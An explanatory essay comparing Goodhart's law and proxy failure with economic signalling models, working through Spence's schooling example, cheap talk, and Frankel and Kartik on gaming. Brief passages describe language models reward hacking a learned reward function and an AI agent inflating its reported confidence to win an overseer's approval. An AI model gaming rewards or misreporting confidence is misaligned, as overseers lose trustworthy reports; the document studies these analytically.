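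The meaning of "strong" changed between the two papers. The 2024 paper used the third row as an example of the strong law because the correlation becomes negative. Majka and El-Mhamdi reserve "strong" for cases where the goal falls to its minimum, so they would call the third row weak.

These theorems describe idealised distributions, mostly at extreme levels of selection, so they cannot show how often real measures fail in this way. Majka and El-Mhamdi call for research into how common heavy-tailed errors are in practice. They also note that they did not consider malicious or adversarial players. This is a limitation for anyone designing real measures, but it helps the comparison with signalling because it makes clear that the failures can occur without such a player.

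### A proxy that leaves something out

Proxy failure doesn't require noise either. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Sven Neth (2026) studies a model by the computer scientists Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell that contains neither random error nor strategic agents. In the model, several features matter, resources are limited, and the proxy includes only some of the features. Maximising the proxy drives every omitted feature to its lowest possible level, because any remaining amount can be traded for more of a feature the proxy includes.

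In Neth's example, the true value of a world is x + y, where x is happiness and y is beauty. Neither can go below 0. Resources are limited so that 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20, which means each further unit of either uses more resources than the last. The best possible world has about 3.32 of each, for a total of 6.64. If somebody maximises happiness alone, because beauty is hard to measure, the result is about 4.25 of happiness and no beauty. This lowers the world's value from 6 to 4.25 if it began with 3 of each, but raises it from 4 to 4.25 if it began with 2 of each.

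Maximising a proxy is therefore sometimes better than doing nothing, and Neth asks when it is worse. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell relied on a condition called Compactness, which roughly means that one cannot keep going in any direction without either running out of resources or falling below a given level of value. Neth finds this condition too weak, because it shows only that things would get worse if the omitted features could fall far enough. In the world that begins with 2 of each, they cannot, because they stop at 0. Neth also finds the condition too strong, because it excludes any scale of value on which there is a limit to how bad things can get.

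Neth proposes two other conditions. *Minimal Balance* holds if every best possible world has more than the minimum of at least one omitted feature. Maximising the proxy then cannot lead to a best possible world. *Actual Balance* holds if some omitted feature is above its minimum now, and every possible world with that feature at its minimum is worse than the present one. Maximising the proxy then eventually leaves things worse than they were. The world with 3 of each meets both conditions, while the world with 2 of each meets only Minimal Balance.

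Actual Balance seems plausible for much of what people care about. A university department that maximises its number of publications could probably accept slightly less significant papers in exchange for more of them, but no number of worthless papers would make up for losing all significance. However, the result establishes only where the process ends, not how soon the decline begins, and someone who notices the decline in time can stop.

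The measure of happiness in this model stays accurate, but the relationship between happiness and overall value breaks down. The loss looks more like waste than misinformation, and it occurs even if nobody wants to look happy.

### Is a winning strategy a sender?

People who want a unified account can reply that these cases do have a sender. According to John and colleagues, the agents that a regulator rewards or selects need not be "even active in any sense", provided they have several ways of producing the proxy and feedback can influence them. Their list of agents includes videos on social media, the brain's representations of food and, for one kind of AI failure, "potential strategies". If a strategy can be an agent, perhaps it can also be a sender, since it displays a score that a regulator acts on.

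Machine learning offers the best case for this reply. Developers often train a language model against a learned reward function, a program that predicts people's ratings of answers. According to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), high scores go with good answers at first, but strong optimisation then pushes the model towards kinds of answer that were rare in the reward function's training data, where superficial features dominate the score. This is an extremal failure, but it is not inevitable, at least in simpler settings. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Karwowski, Bai and colleagues used small simulated tasks with artificial proxies and found that the true reward rose and then fell in only 19.3 per cent of experiments.

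The reply has some force here. Training preserves a style of answering because it scores well, much as evolution preserves the peacock's tail because peahens respond to it. If the tail counts as a signal, a lack of intention alone does not disqualify the style from being one.

But the reply does not apply to the wheat. A plot's luck did not arise or persist because the breeder rewards high yields, and it will be gone next year. The yield is at most a cue. If she replanted the highest-yielding wheat for fifty years, she might end up with wheat that holds more water when she weighs it, which would be much closer to a signal. The wind gauge and the windmills have no such history of selection. Beauty doesn't send a signal when somebody ignores it, either. Neth compares features to parties who bargain over resources, but only to make Minimal Balance plausible.

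One can still define "sender" so broadly that anything with a score qualifies. In their response to the commentaries, John and colleagues admit to using the concept of an agent "rather liberally". This does little harm to a theory of proxies, which requires only something to reward or select. It would do more harm to a theory of signalling, which explains behaviour by what senders gain and lose by signalling. Such a theory can address why the owner of a bad car does not offer to pay for repairs, but it makes no sense to ask what a mediocre line of wheat would have to pay for a better plot. The remedies also differ. Planting the line again will, on average, remove the luck in its first score, but asking a seller for a second inspection report may not help, because a seller who forged the first can forge another.

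## Economic models in which a targeted signal stays reliable

*Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) describes a market in which everyone targets a signal and it remains a perfect measure. This is the best evidence that signalling differs from proxy failure. The result depends on what the signal costs different senders, a question that made no sense for wheat.

### Beliefs that confirm themselves

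In the model, an employer doesn't know how productive an applicant will be when hiring her, so the employer pays her what people with her record produce on average. She can't alter some parts of her record, such as her age. Spence calls these "indices" and uses "signal" only for the parts she can alter at a cost, such as schooling. The cost includes time and effort as well as fees.

Applicants choose the amount of schooling that maximises their wage minus the cost of the schooling. They only need to notice that employers pay more to people with more schooling, and need not think of themselves as signalling. Employers then see how their recruits turn out and revise their beliefs. This changes the wages they offer, which changes how much schooling the next applicants get. An equilibrium is a set of beliefs that is confirmed each time this cycle repeats.

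Because of this cycle, employers in equilibrium rely on what they have learned from people who were already trying to impress them. In the Goodhart's law case, by contrast, the Bank of England relied on statistics from before it started using broad money as a guide, and the relationship then broke down.

### The schooling example

Suppose able applicants produce 2 and less able applicants produce 1. A unit of schooling costs an able applicant 0.5 and a less able one 1, in the same units as wages. Schooling does not make anyone more productive, and nobody enjoys it.

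Employers believe that anyone with at least y\* units of schooling is able, and that everyone else is not. They pay 2 to those who meet the requirement and 1 to those who don't. Nobody gains by exceeding y\* or by stopping partway, so each applicant chooses between y\* and nothing. The employers turn out to be right if two conditions hold:

less able applicants stay away: 1 > 2 − y\*, so y\* > 1

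able applicants meet the requirement: 2 − 0.5y\* > 1, so y\* < 2

Any requirement between 1 and 2 units therefore separates the two types. At exactly 1, the less able are indifferent, and we can assume they skip the schooling. If the requirement is 1.5, an able applicant spends 0.75 and keeps 1.25. A less able applicant doing the same would keep only 0.5, so he takes the wage of 1 instead. Every recruit with schooling produces 2 and every one without it produces 1, so employers have no reason to change their beliefs.

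In this model, schooling is both the measure and the target, and it reveals ability exactly. It does so only because it is a target. If employers ignored schooling, nobody would get any, and all applicants would look the same. This reverses Strathern's sentence, since the measure becomes good when employers start rewarding it.

Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020), in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, found a milder version of this. They simulated people who change their behaviour to influence an algorithm's decision about them, a problem they trace to Goodhart. In some simulations, the manipulation made the algorithm's predictions more accurate, because the people who found it easy to manipulate a behaviour were the ones the algorithm was meant to identify.

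### The single-crossing condition

Spence calls it a "critical assumption" that schooling costs productive people less. Economists usually state this as the *single-crossing condition*, under which the better type has a lower marginal cost than the worse type at every level of the signal.

The name comes from a graph of wages against schooling. For each type of applicant, a line joins the combinations of schooling and wage that she finds equally good. The less able applicant's line is steeper, because she needs an extra 1 in wages to make up for each unit of schooling, while the able applicant needs only 0.5. A steep line and a shallow one can cross only once. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Markets with Asymmetric Information* (2001), written for the economics prize that Spence shared that year, connects the condition with one that James Mirrlees used in his work on income tax.

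The condition isn't sufficient. If schooling came only in blocks of one or three units, one unit would not deter the less able, and three would cost an able applicant 1.5 to gain 1. Schooling could not then work as a signal, even though it still cost able people half as much as the less able.

### Outcomes in which schooling reveals nothing

The same model also has pooling equilibria. Suppose half the applicants are able, so the average applicant produces 1.5. Employers believe that anyone with less than 0.4 units of schooling is less able, and that people with 0.4 or more are a random mixture. Everyone then gets 0.4 units and earns 1.5. After subtracting the cost of schooling, the able keep 1.3 and the less able keep 1.1, and either would earn only 1 without it. Spence concludes that there can be "stable prerequisites for jobs that convey no information". He also describes an equilibrium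 in which nobody gets any schooling, because employers don't expect it to indicate ability.

So the model shows only that a targeted signal can stay reliable. Later theorists tried to determine which outcome is most plausible, and many settled on separation at the lowest requirement that achieves it. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences reports that John Riley found this to be the only signalling equilibrium that survives when employers experiment with wages.

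Suppose nobody has any schooling and everybody earns 1.5. If one employer offers 1.65 to anyone with 0.2 units of schooling, an able applicant would spend 0.1 on schooling and keep 1.55. A less able applicant would spend 0.2 and keep 1.45, which is less than the 1.5 they already earn, so only able people accept. The employer then pays 1.65 for workers who produce 2. An employer can also profit by asking for less schooling when requirements are unnecessarily high. If other employers demand 1.9 units and pay 2, one who demands 1.5 and pays 1.95 will attract the able applicants and still put off the rest.

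In-Koo Cho and David Kreps reached a similar result by restricting what employers may believe about an applicant who does something unexpected. The restriction is reasonable, but employers' experience cannot confirm it, because it concerns how they would interpret choices that nobody makes in equilibrium. Real employers may also be slow to try unusual offers.

### When schooling gets cheaper

If a unit of schooling costs the less able *a* and the able *b*, the footnotes in Spence give the general range of requirements that separate them:

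1/*a* < y\* < 1/*b*

At the lowest requirement, an able applicant spends *b*/*a*. Her outlay therefore depends only on the ratio between the two costs.

| Cost to the less able | Cost to the able | Lowest separating requirement | What an able applicant spends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.67 | 0.83 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | None | – |

In the second row, the less able have found a cheaper way through school. A requirement of 1 unit no longer puts them off, since they could spend 0.6 to gain 1. Employers have to ask for 1.67 units, which raises what able applicants spend from 0.5 to 0.83, but employers still learn exactly who is able.

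If the less able applicants' cost keeps falling, able applicants have to spend more to set themselves apart. As that cost approaches 0.5, they spend almost all of the 1 they gain in wages. Below 0.5, any requirement that deters the less able also deters the able, so the employer can no longer separate them. Until then the employer's information is perfect, and the only warning is the rising cost to able applicants.

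In the third row, both costs have halved. The requirement doubles from 1 to 2 units, but able applicants spend the same 0.5 as before, and employers learn just as much. A fall in the cost of the signal does harm only if the cost falls for the less able in particular.

Employers may not raise the requirement at once, though. Suppose the less able applicants' cost falls to 0.6 per unit and employers still ask for 1 unit. If half of all applicants are able, less able people will get the schooling until the wage for it has dropped to 1.6, at which point they no longer gain from it. By then two-thirds of them have it, and only 60 per cent of the people with schooling are able. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Signaling* (2024) classes such outcomes, which are neither pooling nor separating, as *semi-separating*. Able applicants now keep 1.1 after paying for their schooling. If employers would recognise 1.67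 units as proof of ability, able applicants could spend 0.83 and keep 1.17, so they have a reason to push the requirement up themselves.

### Lost information and wasted resources

At a requirement of 1, the schooling example has no loss of information but a good deal of waste, because half the applicants spend 0.5 each, or 0.25 per applicant overall, on schooling that produces nothing. Schooling provides no information if everyone gets 0.4 units or if nobody gets any, but only the first case involves waste.

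Higher schooling requirements add waste but, as Spence puts it, improve the sorting "not one bit". He gives an example in which able men need 1.1 units of schooling and equally able women need 1.9. Employers judge everyone correctly and none is prejudiced, but proving the same ability costs each able woman 0.95 and each able man 0.55. The difference can persist because employers learn about men from men and about women from women, so the requirement for one group doesn't affect the requirement for the other.

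Signalling can leave everybody worse off. If half the applicants are able and nobody signals, they all earn 1.5. At any separating requirement above 1, the able keep less than 1.5 and the less able get only 1. The able can gain from signalling if they are rare enough, because the wage without signals would then be close to 1. In the original example, they can gain only if fewer than half of all applicants are able. Once the less able applicants' signalling cost has fallen to 0.6, the able can gain only if they make up fewer than one in six applicants.

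Economists who study the two losses treat them separately. Frankel and Kartik (2020), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, count only the receiver's losses, not what the senders spend. They divide the receiver's losses into those from having less informative data and those from not making the best use of the data. They note that a receiver who simply makes the best use of what senders do can get full information when the signalling game has a separating equilibrium, but not when senders differ in two hidden traits.

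Vaccari (2026), in *The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling*, includes both kinds of loss. He studies applicants who can buy AI help with a piece of writing that employers will judge. His measure of welfare is, in simplified form:

welfare = average ability − resources used − (λ/2) × average squared error

The error is the gap between an applicant's ability and the receiver's estimate of it, and λ is the weight on accuracy. In the schooling example with half the applicants able, separation uses resources of 0.25 per applicant and has no error. If nobody signals, applicants use no resources, but every estimate is wrong by 0.5, so the average squared error is 0.25. Separation is better only if λ is above 2. When the less able applicants' cost falls to 0.6, separation uses more resources and λ has to be above 3.33. When λ is below these thresholds, society is better off if nobody signals, even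 though separation would fully reveal each applicant's ability to employers.

### Partial failure

People who see signalling as a kind of proxy failure have several replies to Spence. One is that the failure can be partial, as John and colleagues allow.

This reply doesn't work against the separating equilibrium, where there is no divergence. It works better against the semi-separating one, where 40 per cent of people with schooling are not able, although everyone with schooling was able before copying became cheaper. Real signals are probably more like this. Spence says that random differences in people's costs will prevent employers from telling everyone apart. Even then, an imperfect signal hasn't necessarily got worse. If half the population is able and nobody would get schooling without the reward, employers know more when 60 per cent of people with degrees are able than they would if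 they had never rewarded degrees.

### Eroding the cost difference

A stronger reply is that the cost difference isn't fixed. In Spence's model, applicants choose how much schooling to get, but not how to get it. If less able applicants look for cheaper ways to get it, like the used-car seller in *Signaling isn't about signaling, it's about Goodhart*, they may shrink the cost difference that makes schooling a reliable signal.

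Vaccari shows how this could happen even if the less able don't do the work. In his model, AI saves less able applicants more effort, which narrows the gap in effort between them and able applicants. A provider can profit from making its tool better for the less able even when they buy nothing from it. The improvement makes imitation easier, so able applicants have to write something more impressive to prove themselves, and they buy more AI help to write it. In one of his examples, the employer still learns everyone's ability exactly, but the extra writing and the cost of developing the tool outweigh the effort saved.

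The gap in marginal cost can also reverse over part of the range of letter quality. Suppose improving a letter by hand costs an able applicant 0.5 per unit and a less able one 1. For a fee of 0.5, either can use an AI tool that cuts the cost per unit to 0.2 for the able applicant and 0.3 for the less able one. The fee is worth paying for the less able applicant above about 0.71 units, but for the able one only above about 1.67. Between those points, only the less able applicant uses the tool, so further improvement costs them 0.3 per unit, compared with 0.5 for the able applicant.

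A slightly better letter is then not evidence of ability, because less able applicants can improve theirs at lower cost. If three-quarters of applicants are able, they can all end up sending the same letter of about 0.71 units. An able applicant would have to spend about 0.86 more to regain the advantage she had at 0.71, but being recognised as able is worth only another 0.25 to her. Any given letter still costs her less in total than it costs a less able applicant, so the shared letter would count as a signal under the definition in LessWrong's wiki. The single-crossing condition is stricter, because it requires each further improvement to cost her less as well.

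In the extreme case, the cost of signalling no longer differs between workers. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) simulates a labour market in which every worker can write a customised proposal at no cost, and in equilibrium the proposals give employers no information.

This reply shows that a signal's reliability depends on something that senders, or companies that sell to them, may be able to destroy. It also explains why a signal may need more and more effort to stay informative. John and colleagues call this a *proxy treadmill*, an arms race in which senders find easier ways to produce the proxy and receivers demand more of it or add new proxies.

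But the reply doesn't show that erosion is inevitable. New methods may help able people as much as less able ones, for example by halving both groups' signalling costs, and receivers can turn to signals that are harder to copy. In Vaccari's model, employers can use a supervised work trial, and if the trial can be long enough, the two types always separate. Lengthening a trial can backfire if it is still too short, because the AI provider may respond by selling to less able applicants instead, so that everyone sends the same signals. Where the cost difference has narrowed but not disappeared, employers may lose no information.

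### Waste as a failure

The remaining reply is that the waste is itself a failure if society's goal is to match people to jobs using few resources. Spence partly accepts an objection to this, that sorting people has social value. He calls the objection "well founded" and says that one has to compare schooling with realistic alternatives. In his example, each person is equally productive whoever hires them, so sorting has no social value. If able people were wasted in ordinary jobs, the benefits of sorting might outweigh the resources spent on schooling.

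If it doesn't, there is a real failure relative to a social goal, but nobody in the model uses schooling to measure how well the labour market serves society. Suppose a government did, and set a target for the number of graduates in the hope of raising output. It would get more graduates but no more output. That would be a good example of Goodhart's law, but only the government's proxy would have failed. Employers could still rely on the same degree as their own proxy.

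The two goals can even conflict. By Vaccari's measure, if accuracy has little weight, society gains when schooling stops revealing ability and people stop paying for it. Someone who calls both waste and lost information proxy failure would have to say that the degree failed both when it revealed ability, because it was wasteful, and when it stopped revealing it.

### Honest talk that costs nothing

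Some signals involve neither loss. Economists call a message *cheap talk* if sending it has no direct effect on anyone's payoff. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, imagine a company, Rayco, that has a demanding job and an easy one to fill and doesn't know whether Sally is able. If she is able, she values the demanding job at 2 and the easy one at 0, because it would bore her. If she isn't, she values the easy job at 1 and the demanding one at 0, because it would overwhelm her. Rayco also wants her in the job that suits her, so she tells the truth and Rayco believes her, even though there is no direct penalty for lying.

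Sally chooses her words for their effect on Rayco, just as an applicant chooses her schooling. Her words stay informative because able and less able people want different responses. A cost difference is therefore only one way to keep a signal reliable, needed when everybody wants the same response. If the demanding job is better paid and Sally would take it whatever her ability, able and less able people will both say they are able, and Rayco will learn nothing from talk. Spence (2001), in *Signaling in Retrospect and the Informational Structure of Markets*, similarly says that signals are uncomplicated when the parties have the same incentives, but that in markets their incentives usually match only imperfectly.

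When interests are only partly shared, vague statements can stay reliable even if precise ones would not. Farrell and Rabin describe a model by Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel in which Sally wants Rayco to overestimate her ability, but only a little, since she would struggle in a job far beyond her. Suppose ability is spread evenly from 0 to 1, she would like Rayco's estimate to be 0.1 too high, and she dislikes errors in either direction equally. If she could name an exact figure, she would add 0.1 and Rayco would learn to subtract it, so she would add more. But suppose Rayco listens only for "low" or "high", and takes "low" to mean about 0.15 and "high" about 0.65. Someone whose ability is 0.3 would like Rayco to believe 0.4, which is halfway between the two, so she doesn't mind which she says. Everyone below 0.3 prefers to say "low" and everyone above it prefers "high", so Rayco's interpretation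 is correct on average. If Sally wanted Rayco's estimate to be too high by 0.25 or more, even these two words would tell Rayco nothing about her ability.

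## Economic models in which aiming at a signal destroys information

Applicants in Spence's model differ in only one hidden trait, an ability that employers want and that also makes schooling easier. Many real signals depend on a second hidden trait. Suppose Ann would score 70 on an admissions test if no college looked at the result, and Ben would score 60. Ben's parents can afford a good tutor and Ann's can't. If colleges give the test little weight, Ben hardly uses the tutor and scores 64 to Ann's 71. If the test decides nearly everything, Ben scores 80 to Ann's 75, and a college that wants the student who knew more to begin with will pick Ben over Ann.

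*Muddled Information* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) analyses signals of this kind. Ann's 70 is her *natural action*, what she would do if nobody were judging it. Her *gaming ability* is how easily or willingly she raises the signal above that level. It can reflect skill, money, a stronger desire for the reward or fewer scruples about cheating. The college sees one number and cannot tell how much of it comes from her natural action and how much from her gaming ability.

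### One score and two hidden traits

Write η (eta) for natural action, γ (gamma) for gaming ability and x for the score. Let β (beta) be the reward for each extra point. In a simplified version of the model, a student chooses the x that maximises

βx − (x − η)² / (2γ)

The first few points above η cost her almost nothing, and each further point costs more than the last. She stops when the next point would cost as much as it earns. That point costs (x − η)/γ, so she chooses

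x = η + βγ

If Ann's γ is 5 and Ben's is 20, Ann scores 71 and Ben scores 64 when the reward is 0.2 per point. When the reward is 1 per point, Ann scores 75 and Ben scores 80.

The single-crossing condition fails here. At a score of 72, the next point would cost Ann 0.4 and Ben 0.6, so Ann, who has the higher natural score, has the lower cost, as in Spence's model. But at 75, the next point would cost Ann 1 and Ben 0.75. Any score high enough to deter Ben would also deter Ann.

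In a large population where the two traits are unrelated and each has a variance of 1, the variance of the scores is 1 + β², of which 1 comes from natural action and β² from gaming ability.

| Reward per point (β) | Share of variance from natural action | Share from gaming ability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 80% | 20% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 20% | 80% |

Frankel and Kartik prove a more general version of this. As the incentive to take higher actions grows, those actions reveal more about gaming ability and less about natural action. The incentive can grow because the stakes rise or because the signal becomes easier to manipulate.

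### Failure for one receiver and success for another

The table shows Goodhart's law at work for a college that wants to know what students had learned before they started preparing. The more the college rewards the score, the less the score reveals about natural action. But the score becomes more informative for some receivers, those who want to know about gaming ability. Frankel and Kartik point out that the ability to study for a test may itself predict how well a student will do in later courses.

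An investigator looking for cheats benefits even more clearly from gaming. *Who's Gaming the System?* (2024) is about finding the insurance plans most willing to exaggerate diagnoses to raise their payments. The plans face the same payment formula and the same cost of altering a record, but they differ in their aversion to gaming. If the formula paid nothing for a diagnosis, an unscrupulous plan would report the same numbers as an honest one with similar patients, and the investigator couldn't tell from the reports which was which.

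So a single reward can make the same scores a worse proxy for one goal and a better proxy for another. The reports become a good measure of gaming for the investigator only once they are a target. Schooling becomes informative in the same way in Spence's model.

### How much weight to give a score that people can game

In their later article, Frankel and Kartik ask what a receiver should do about gaming. Suppose a college awards scholarships and wants each award to match the student's natural action as closely as possible. It announces a rule:

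award = βx + a constant

Here β is both the weight the college gives to the score and the reward for an extra point, so it determines how much students game the score. Students again choose x = η + βγ, and the two traits are again unrelated, each with a variance of 1.

The constant can correct for the average amount of gaming, so only differences from the average matter. Measured that way, the error in a student's award is

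β(η + βγ) − η = β²γ − (1 − β)η

and averaging its square over all students gives

mean squared error = (1 − β)² + β⁴

If β is low, the college gives too little weight to real differences between students, so (1 − β)² is large. If β is high, students who are good at gaming get awards they don't deserve, so β⁴ is large.

If the college ignores the scores and gives everyone the same award, β is 0 and the error is 1. If it instead relies on old scores, from before any money depended on them, it sets β at 1, because those scores equalled natural action exactly. Students then respond, and the error is β⁴ = 1, the same as if the college had ignored the scores. The error would be larger if the college also failed to correct the constant for the average amount of gaming.

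After a year of this, the college can re-estimate the relationship from the new scores. The weight that best fits scores produced under a given β is 1/(1 + β²), which for a β of 1 is 0.5. But if the college switches to 0.5, students game less, and the best-fitting weight rises to 0.8. Repeating the exercise gives 0.61, then 0.73, and eventually the weight settles where it equals its own best fit:

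β = 1/(1 + β²), so β³ + β = 1 and β ≈ 0.68

Frankel and Kartik call this a *fixed point*. The college is making the best use of the scores it gets, and its error is 0.32.

It can still do better. To minimise (1 − β)² + β⁴, set its derivative to zero:

−2(1 − β) + 4β³ = 0, so 2β³ + β = 1 and β ≈ 0.59

This brings the error down to 0.29.

### Why it helps to underuse the data

Frankel and Kartik distinguish two losses. The *information loss* is the error that would remain even if the college made the best possible use of the scores, and the *misallocation loss* is the rest of the error.

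| Policy | β | Information loss | Misallocation loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore the scores | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Commit to a low weight | 0.59 | 0.26 | 0.03 | 0.29 |
| Fixed point | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0 | 0.32 |
| Ignore the gaming | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 |

The scores reveal natural action perfectly when the college ignores them, but then the college gets no benefit from them. At the fixed point, the college uses all the information in the scores, but they contain less information than they would if the college ignored them.

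Lowering β slightly from the fixed point adds very little misallocation loss, because that loss is at its minimum there and nearly flat around it. Information loss isn't at a minimum there, so the same step reduces it by more. For example, reducing β by 0.01 adds about 0.0004 to the misallocation loss and takes about 0.006 off the information loss. Each further reduction lowers information loss by less and adds more misallocation loss, until at β = 0.59 lowering β more is no longer worthwhile.

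The college has to commit to the lower weight in advance, because it will later be tempted to abandon it. Once students have responded to a β of 0.59, the best-fitting weight for their scores is 0.74, and switching to that weight after the test would reduce the college's error to 0.26. But next year's students would expect the switch and prepare harder, and further adjustments would take the college back to the fixed point.

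A large search engine or online shop may be able to keep such a commitment, since websites and sellers adjust to that one company's rules. A lender with many rivals probably can't, because if it deliberately underuses credit records, it will misprice some loans and its competitors will profit from the mistakes. Frankel and Kartik therefore treat the fixed point as a prediction of what competitive markets will do. They suggest that more competition among colleges may make admissions less accurate. They extrapolate this from the model and offer no data for it, but it is an unusual case of competition making information worse.

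A receiver who can't promise to underuse information may be able to avoid seeing some of it. *Bayesian Elicitation* (Whitmeyer, 2019) finds that a receiver can learn more from a sender by limiting how much she observes of what the sender does. In a large class of games where the receiver chooses between two actions, well-designed limits serve her as well as committing to a decision rule would. For instance, a college might ask the testing company to report only broad bands of scores.

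The improvement from 0.32 to 0.29 is modest, but it can be much larger when the two traits are related. Suppose the sellers with the worst products are also the ones most willing to pay for fake reviews, which Frankel and Kartik think plausible. Fake reviews then bring the ratings of bad products closer to those of good ones. If the shop responds by giving more weight to the small differences that remain, fake reviews become more profitable and the ratings move even closer together. In the most extreme case, the fixed point is almost as bad as ignoring the ratings, but a shop that commits to a lower weight can rank products almost perfectly.

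Frankel and Kartik consider only linear rules for the receiver, and they acknowledge that nonlinear ones can usually do better. Their result also depends on the college caring mainly about natural action. If the college wants to match a weighted average of the two traits, then in the worked example it should commit to a *higher* β than the fixed point once gaming ability has more than about 38 per cent of the weight. If it cared only about gaming ability, re-estimating β every year would drive it towards 0, because smaller rewards lead to less gaming and so to less evidence of who is good at it. Committing to a β of about 0.71 would keep students gaming and reduce the error from 1 to 0.75.

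The calculation leaves out what students spend on tutors. In this model, a student's spending is proportional to β², so cutting β from 0.68 to 0.59 reduces it by about a quarter. Giving the score less weight therefore both improves information and reduces waste. Employers in Spence's separating equilibrium would learn nothing more from such a commitment, because they already lose no information. If preparing for the test taught students something useful, the spending would not be pure waste, and the college would have a reason to set β higher.

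### Higher stakes and more receivers

The amount of gaming also depends on how much students care about the award. With stakes s, students choose x = η + sβγ, and the fixed point satisfies β = 1/(1 + s²β²). The worked example had stakes of 1 and an error of 0.32. With stakes of 2, β settles at 0.5 and the error rises to 0.50. With stakes of 10, β settles at 0.2 and the error is 0.80. Ignoring the score would give an error of 1, so the score is still useful, but it has lost most of its value.

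Stakes can rise without the original receiver doing anything. Suppose only banks look at people's credit records, and then landlords start looking at them too. If both want to know the same thing and a good record is worth as much with landlords as with banks, the stakes double. The banks' error rises to 0.50, although they see the same records as before. Frankel and Kartik call this a new kind of externality, in which showing people's actions to more observers can leave existing observers less well informed.

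In Spence's model, by contrast, if adding receivers doubled the gain from a degree, it would take twice as much schooling to deter less able applicants, and able applicants would spend twice as much to prove themselves. Employers could tell the two groups apart either way, so the extra spending would be wasted.

### Gaming that the receiver can subtract

People can also game a measure heavily without making it less informative. In *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning* (2023), Hennessy and Goodhart himself consider a statistician who estimates a prediction formula from clean historical data and then publishes it. The people whose outcomes the formula predicts want a high prediction, and they can alter their data at a cost the statistician knows.

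Suppose the formula adds 2 points to the prediction for each unit of some input, and raising the reported input by *a* units costs *a*²/2. Everyone raises it by 2 units, the point beyond which raising it further would cost more than it gains. This adds 4 points to every prediction, so the old formula becomes less accurate, as Goodhart's law would suggest. Because the added error is the same for everyone, the statistician can subtract 4 from the constant and predict exactly as well as before.

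Each person spends 2 on altering the data and ends up with the prediction they would have had if nobody had done so. The gaming continues because anyone who stopped would save 2 but lose 4 points. Hennessy and Goodhart call this an inefficient equilibrium. They add that a statistician who cares only about accuracy will give the inputs more weight than is best for society, because other people pay for the manipulation. In their model, averaging several formulas reduces the cost.

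The right correction depends on how the cost of manipulation varies with the true input. If the cost rises with the percentage change, as may be the case with a company's accounts, people with larger true figures inflate them by more. Suppose the cost is *a*²/(2x), where x is the true input. If the statistician publishes a weight of 1 instead of 2, everyone doubles their reported input, and half the weight on twice the input gives the original prediction. This flattens the formula, much as Frankel and Kartik recommend, but here it removes the error entirely. Hennessy and Goodhart attribute the difference to heterogeneity in how people respond to incentives in Frankel and Kartik's model.

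In these examples, the statistical regularity in the old data has collapsed, as Goodhart's 1975 remark predicts, but the measure is as informative as ever to anyone who knows how people have responded. The old formula fails as a proxy because it doesn't correct for that response. Discussions of Goodhart's law usually don't distinguish this kind of failure from a loss of information in the measure itself.

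### When more gaming is better

*Manipulable Data, Goodhart's Law, and Credit Risk Prediction*, by Gamba and Hennesy, applies these ideas to lending. A lender predicts each borrower's chance of repaying from a figure such as the ratio of assets to debt, and charges riskier borrowers more. Borrowers can overstate this figure, and those with poor credit gain more from doing so, because the interest rate falls fastest when the predicted chance of repayment is low. For example, if a defaulting borrower repays nothing and the lender just breaks even, raising the predicted chance from 50 to 60 per cent lowers the interest rate from 100 to 67 per cent, while raising it from 80 to 90 per cent lowers the rate only from 25 to 11 per cent.

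If a lender estimates the formula from clean data, uses it to set interest rates and then re-estimates it, the constant, the weight on the figure or both will have fallen. The exception is a figure that never predicted repayment. Its weight starts at zero and stays there, because borrowers gain nothing by changing the figure.

In one version of the model, borrowers can either leave the figure alone or raise it by a fixed amount, at a cost that varies by borrower and that the lender can't see. Frankel and Kartik recommend a lower weight in what looks like the same situation. Gamba and Hennessy find that a lower weight is best when the figure is a weak predictor, because it discourages manipulation. But when the figure is a strong predictor, the lender may do best by committing to a weight above the one in the clean data, so that every borrower manipulates the figure.

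Suppose, for example, that borrowers can add 10 points to their score by gaming it. If half of them do, a score of 610 may belong to an honest borrower or to a dishonest one whose true score is 600. If all of them do, everyone with a score of 610 has a true score of 600, and the lender can subtract the 10 points. The lender's information is best when either nobody or everybody games, and worst somewhere in between. Borrowers still differ in how hard they find gaming, but those differences no longer affect the scores once everyone games to the same extent.

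This depends on the amount of manipulation being fixed. When borrowers can choose how much to overstate, at a cost that rises with the square of the overstatement, committing to a formula gives numerically similar results to re-estimating it until it stops changing. So the advice to encourage gaming applies only in special cases. Lenders would also have to be comfortable with pushing honest borrowers to misreport at the borrowers' own expense.

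### Reports that are false but still useful

*The Endogeneity of Miscalibration* (Lovén and Tarkoma, 2026) analyses a measure that loses information without harming the receiver who causes the loss. An agent wants approval for an action and reports the probability that the action will succeed. The agent loses money for inaccurate reports but gains from approval, so it has a reason to exaggerate. One application is an AI system that reports its confidence before a person lets it act.

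In their running example, the receiver wants to approve actions with at least a 0.4 chance of success. Approval is worth 0.09 to the agent, and the expected penalty for a false report is the square of the difference between the report and the true probability. If the receiver approved every report of 0.4 or more, an agent with a true probability of only 0.1 could exaggerate by 0.3 to win approval, because the expected penalty would be no more than 0.09. The receiver therefore approves only reports of 0.7 or more. The expected penalty for reporting 0.7 exceeds the value of approval only for agents below 0.4, so the receiver approves exactly the right actions, although every agent between 0.4 and 0.7 falsely reports 0.7.

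Lovén and Tarkoma prove that this holds generally. Whenever perfect sorting is possible, any rule that achieves it gives some agents a reason to misreport. A receiver who only has to approve or refuse loses nothing. But another reader of the reports, such as an insurer who needs the actual probabilities, can no longer tell 0.4 from 0.7. The insurer's proxy has failed because of how the receiver uses the reports, and the receiver has no reason to change that.

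Here the receiver can sort perfectly with a rule that raises the chance of approval gradually, from zero for a report of 0.55 to certainty for a report of 0.7. If the receiver caps the steepness below that, perfect sorting is no longer possible. Frankel and Kartik's advice to respond less strongly to a signal is therefore not a general remedy for gaming.

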